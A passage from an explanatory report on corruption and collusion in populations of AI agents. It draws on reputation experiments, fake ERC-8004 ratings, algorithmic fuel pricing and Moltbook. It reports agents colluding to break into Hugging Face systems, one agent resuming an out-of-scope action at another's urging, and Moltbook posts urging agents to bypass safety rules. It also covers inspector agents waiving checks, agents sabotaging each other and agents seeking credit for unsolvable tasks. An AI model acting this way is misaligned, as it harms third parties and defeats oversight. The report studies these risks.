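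A program carried out the removals in these games, and agents may be reluctant to remove one another themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery that could no longer feed them all, and voted on laws they had written. A law removing one member won approval 8% of the time when the ballot named that member, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. The members facing removal had done nothing wrong, so agents might be more willing to expel a cheat. Still, agents may find it easier to agree in advance on a rule for expulsion than to vote on a particular colleague.

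### Reputation and gossip

Reputation can discourage bad behaviour without removing anyone, because agents can refuse to deal with those they distrust. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, decided whether to stay in contact, and could gossip about the partner to others. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end of each of three games.

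| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Investing and repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the benefit came from agents keeping assessments of their own partners. Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of it was praise, which doesn't warn agents about cheats.

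Gossip matters more when agents never meet the same partner twice. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff so that another gains a larger amount. The recipient cannot return the favour, but can tell everyone what the donor did. Without gossip, agents running on six of eight models never gave anything. With it, donors gave between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. When two agents colluded by giving nothing, praising each other and slandering the rest, they usually ended up worse off than the ordinary agents, who compared the gossip with their own experience.

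Zhu and colleagues also show mathematically that gossip makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If agents care enough about future rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they give only to those with a good record. But there is another in which nobody gives, because everyone ignores the gossip or everyone lies. A population with a gossip channel can therefore still be stuck. The experiments do not show whether agents could leave that state, because their populations did not start with a history of refusing and lying.

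Agents that help everyone can also weaken a reputation system. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains the problem using the same kind of game. Suppose a donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 3. Refusing to help agents with bad records keeps free riders out if donors know a recipient's record more than a third of the time. But agents that help everyone do just as well while there are no free riders, so they can spread. Once they are common, free riders can succeed by taking their help and giving none. A monitor that never reports anyone could similarly make corruption safe for others, even if it takes no bribes.

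Some rules prevent this by treating a refusal to help a known cheat as good behaviour. Yet agents do not always learn to support those who punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish cheats and those who let cheats off. When the agents were prompted to be very bold and vengeful, in two of ten runs nearly all of them cheated, and they punished the agents that punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues think the cheats saw such punishment as disrupting order.

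*CoopEval* (2026) compared reputation with three alternatives: repeated play, mediators that make decisions on the players' behalf, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on the outcome. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at getting capable models to cooperate. But a contract that pays an inspector for a particular outcome can be a bribe, so an operator would have to restrict what agents can contract for.

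### Starting again under a new name

Ye and Steinhardt's agents could not return after removal. If they could have returned under a new name, they would have restarted with a score of 2/3, exactly enough for their reports to trigger a check. An agent whose false reports had ruined its score would therefore have gained by re-registering.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how much such fresh starts harm a community. Players meet random partners and can see everything done under each partner's current name. Both earn 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But a cheat can return as a newcomer if players are free to change their names.

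The community can deter players from cheating and returning under new names if veterans cheat some of the newcomers they meet, which makes an established name worth keeping. Honest newcomers are cheated too, because veterans can't tell them from returning cheats. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, Friedman and Resnick's formula implies that veterans must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to outweigh the 1 point a player gains by cheating. The community then earns about 5% less than it would under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes.

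An entry fee would have a similar effect, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may shut out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once for a given marketplace. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, then uses a cryptographic technique called a blind signature to certify a pseudonym without seeing it. Other players don't learn who the person is, but they know that the person cannot return under a second trusted name.

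The rule of one identifier each is harder to apply to AI agents because an operator can start a thousand of them in a minute. The limit would have to apply to the person or company responsible for the agents.

### Whether copies should share a record

Two copies of a model are more alike than two employees of the same firm, so the behavior of one copy is evidence about the other. For example, a buyer who knew that Claude Opus 5.5 agents had refused to copy cheats in the reward hacking experiments would have some reason to trust another Claude Opus 5.5 agent with no record of its own.

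Copies can still behave differently if their instructions or memories differ, as Cahyono's colluders and their copies with erased memories did. A useful record would therefore cover the model version, the operator and the individual agent, and note when somebody erased the agent's memory.

Sharing a record has risks too. Honest copies could inherit distrust they had not earned, as newcomers do in Tirole's model of collective reputation. An agent might also favor its own copies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling agents how closely a partner's decisions resemble their own can lead them to cooperate, though models differ greatly in how they respond. Such cooperation is helpful between trading partners but could be harmful between an inspector and the agent it inspects.

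### Registries in use

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol uses "agent cards" to help AI agents find one another, and Decentralized Identifiers, a web standard, give an agent a lasting identity, but neither records how an agent has behaved. ERC-8004, a proposed standard that has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, is meant to record behavior. It has separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work.

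*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Operators had registered more than 173,000 agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. The registry for independent checks had no confirmed deployment. The table summarizes the ratings.

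| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no ratings left once fakes are removed | Typical cost of lifting a score above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 74% | 16% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 59% | 78% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 122,798 | 91% | 87% | 0.27 cents |

Faking a reputation is easy because anyone can rate an agent without having dealt with it. ERC-8004 forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate from there. More than 98% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Destroying a reputation is just as easy, because the standard sets no sensible limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had an average of 99.9 from 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut that average to zero.

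ERC-8004's designers warn against relying on the raw average of an agent's ratings and expect other services to judge which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist. The standard had given agents persistent names, but their ratings were almost useless as evidence of how they behaved.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the harm from fake identities by having agents extend only a fixed amount of trust to one another. If honest agents are willing to risk $100 in total on a group of strangers, they still risk only $100 after the group's owner adds a thousand fake members who all vouch for each other. This approach doesn't require identifying the fakes, but a group that had earned a lot of trust before turning corrupt could still abuse it.

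### When reputation protects the corrupt

A reputation system helps corruption if the raters benefit from that corruption. An inspector that waives checks will get excellent ratings from those it inspects, much as lenient auditors in Gujarat attracted clients. Fear of retaliation can also inflate ratings. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay users hesitated to leave bad feedback for this reason. Among the 90 agents, bad ratings from corrupt colleagues would lower the tipping point, as other kinds of retaliation do. An operator could avoid both problems by counting only ratings from those harmed by waived checks, such as the users of the finished work.

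Penalties for false reports become dangerous if the checker is corrupt. Under Ye and Steinhardt's escalating penalty, a new agent's score falls from 2/3 to 2/21 after three rejected reports, even if all three were true. Seven agents with that record would then be needed to trigger one check. The system that removes failed reporters would be worse, because it would expel honest agents and leave the corrupt ones in place. Both systems therefore need an outside audit of the checker, which could plant known violations and see whether the checker confirms them.

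Distrust of newcomers can also keep a population corrupt, because replacing corrupt agents with honest ones achieves little if nobody will deal with the replacements. Corrupt veterans could even demand favours in return for a good first rating. Registries can record when a name first appeared, but if names are free, a new name does not prove that the agent or its operator is new. An operator could instead give newcomers small jobs and have an outside auditor check the results, so that newcomers could build a record without a corrupt colleague vouching for them.

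## What has been observed in deployed agent systems

The fake ratings on ERC-8004 come from a system in everyday use, but they are probably better evidence about the agents' owners than about the agents. There are fewer field records of how automated systems treat one another, and the main ones do not show a high-corruption equilibrium. The closest parallel is at German petrol stations, where pricing software much simpler than today's AI agents seems to have learned to keep prices high.

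### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office, which passes the prices on to apps and websites so that drivers can find cheap fuel. In 2017, pricing software that learns from past sales and rivals' prices became widely available. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) studied what then happened to the stations' margins, meaning the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price.

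Stations do not announce that they use such software, so the researchers inferred adoption from their prices. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if it changed abruptly in at least two of these ways within four weeks. By this measure, both stations adopted the software in about 100 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations.

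Average margins rose by about 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, when both stations adopted the software, but did not clearly change when only one did. Stations with no competitor in their postcode also saw no clear change. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too, so the increase probably came from weaker competition.

Margins took about a year to rise clearly, as the table shows. Its last column gives the plausible range for the true figure.

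| Time since both stations adopted | Estimated rise in margin, cents per litre | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 | 0 to 2.4 |
| More than a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

The delay is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, although the ranges are too wide to date the change precisely. Once both stations had the software, they were 18 percentage points more likely to match each other's price cuts within five minutes, but no quicker to match price rises. In markets without the software, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about 10% of days. This practically stopped when both stations adopted the software.

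A petrol station has less reason to cut its price when its rival matches cuts quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 11 cents a litre, earning €11 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts 50 litres an hour from its rival, it earns €13.50 an hour until the rival matches the cut, and €9 an hour afterwards. Over two hours, compared with leaving its price alone, the station gains 50 cents if the rival takes an hour to respond, but loses about €3.60 if the rival takes five minutes.

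Neither station then gains by cutting its price alone, just as no member of a corrupt population gains by becoming honest alone. But the high margins don't look like lock-in, because a history of high prices didn't cause them. Margins in these markets were ordinary at first and rose under the new software. The data end in December 2018 and don't show whether margins would have fallen again if a station had dropped the software.

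The size of the effect is also uncertain. Assad estimated it at 28% in a 2020 draft, while Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, estimated it at almost 40% in markets with two or three stations. In the published article, Assad and colleagues (2024) confirm that margins in these markets rose only if every station adopted the software.

In a direct comparison, stations with and without the software have nearly the same margins. The researchers think this comparison is misleading because stations may have adopted the software in response to local conditions. To estimate the software's effect, they instead used the number of other stations of the same brand that had adopted it. That method works only if the brands that promoted the software did not also raise margins in some other way. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.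 They also say that nobody outside the companies can observe whether competing stations bought the same program.

### Later evidence from Sweden and California

Sweden has better records of which stations use software. In *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg (2025) examined the records for 2021 to 2023 and found that only a handful of stations used AI. Their margins were on average somewhat lower with AI, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This may not contradict the German result, because most of these few adopters probably faced rivals without AI. In Germany, too, margins did not rise when a station adopted AI but its rivals did not.

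Most of the Swedish pricing algorithms followed fixed rules, and three of the four major chains bought theirs from outside suppliers. In markets with two stations, the algorithms seemed to respond to price cuts faster than people did, so a program can match price cuts quickly without being able to learn.

Competitors might also keep prices high by handing their pricing to the same supplier. More than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, of helping them coordinate. ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*, a law firm's briefing, reports that a group of Californians sued petrol station owners and franchisors on 22 June 2026, alleging that a common algorithm gave the stations access to confidential information and let them inflate prices. Popular Information's *Gas stations are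 using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* names the supplier as Kalibrate, which advertises that it sets prices for eight of the ten largest US fuel retailers.

The plaintiffs rely on a California law that, since January 2026, has explicitly covered common pricing algorithms. Their claims remain allegations, and courts have given mixed rulings in similar cases. If the claims are true, the coordination should be easier to undo than any that may have developed in Germany, because changing one program would change prices at every station that uses it.

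### Votes and manipulation on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts, and votes feed into a reputation score called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that the homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received about 97% of all upvotes.

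Researchers disagree about whether agents changed their behaviour to win votes. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after one of their posts attracted many upvotes. Their later posts also drifted from their declared personas. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents moved towards the kinds of post that won upvotes. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback did not lead agents to adapt, and that no agent stayed influential for long.

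Ye and Steinhardt cite a study by Riegler and Gautam in which agents seeking influence posted manipulative material to win votes. Other studies cited in *The Moltbook Files* describe appeals to "liberation" that encouraged agents to bypass their safety rules, and coordinated groups that stole access keys. *MoltNet* reports that agents also objected when others broke a community's norms. These objections could restrain misconduct or protect it, depending on the norm.

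It is hard to tell how much of this the agents did on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that anyone with an API key, a kind of password for programs, could post as any registered agent. An analysis of the network's first three days concluded that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" whether people or AI had written the content. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, checked several of the most widely shared screenshots and found that they either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

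Human involvement could also explain some of the apparent vote-seeking. An owner who saw a post do well might have told the agent to post more, which would produce the pattern in *MoltNet* even if the agent paid no attention to votes.

Even if agents wrote every post, seeking votes isn't corruption, because writing a post requires no entrusted power. Trading upvotes would be closer to corruption, because the agents would be abusing the small power they have to judge other agents' work.

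### Agents that adopt one another's goals

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, and no human directed the intrusion.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which was that agents adopted goals from one another. The agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. One agent recognised that an action was outside its task and paused, but continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked for the group, while others refused to take part.

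This was collusion, and it suggests that agents can override one another's judgement even when nobody has designed an experiment to make them. It is less clear how many of the agents' goals came from other agents. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents were trying to get credit for tasks that could not be solved. Many may therefore have had the same motive before they made contact. The evaluation also lacked safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so the incident is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

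### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) consists mostly of experiments, and acknowledges that very little is known about how agents behave together in complex real settings. One experiment was inspired by behaviour Anthropic had seen in deployment. Three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not know about one another at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled.

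These agents were in conflict, so their behaviour says little about corruption. Another of Anthropic's findings is more relevant, because it affects how a population might cross a tipping point. Copies of the same model often made identical choices. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents chose exactly the same name for a branch of their code. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, copies matched prices to the penny even when they had no way to send messages. (Keppo and colleagues' five sellers barely colluded, so the result may depend on the design of the game.)

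If the 90 agents were this similar, a situation that led one to waive a check might lead most of them to waive it, which could push an honest population past its tipping point in a single round.

### What is missing from the field data

Most of the records are too short to reveal lock-in. *MoltNet* covers one month. The German data run for about 18 months after most of the adopting stations began using the software, and margins were slow to rise during that time. To observe lock-in, researchers would need to follow a population long after the original cause of its corruption had gone, while its members, memories and rules stayed much the same. Operators that often replace their models may rarely leave a population unchanged for that long. These changes could make lock-in less common, but they also make it harder to study.

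The records also don't measure corruption. Petrol margins can rise for lawful reasons, and counts of votes or hostile posts don't show whether an agent abused a power. A company could measure corruption much as the Gujarat trial did, by rechecking a random sample of the work its reviewing agents had approved. It would record whether each reviewer had seen the necessary evidence and whether the agent under review had done the reviewer any favours. On Moltbook, researchers could test whether agents upvote those that upvote them, regardless of what those agents post.

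Without such checks, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that corruption is rare. Agents that approve each other's work without reading it have no reason to report this, and if most of the work is correct, users may not notice the errors for a long time.

A comparison between populations with different histories would be the most valuable evidence and is probably the hardest to obtain. Moltbook has no counterpart with the same agents and rules but a different past, and all the German markets began without the software. A company might create the comparison by accident if a faulty reward led some of its teams of agents to approve work unread, and the company then corrected the reward and gave every team the same rules. It would be field evidence of lock-in if the affected teams still approved more work unread than the others months later, with all teams running on the same model.

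The company would then need to find out why the habit persisted. Among Cahyono's colluding pairs, the main cause was each agent's own memory. To check, the company could place a new agent with an empty memory in each team. If newcomers to the affected teams also began approving work unread, while newcomers to the other teams did not, their colleagues' behaviour would be the likely cause.
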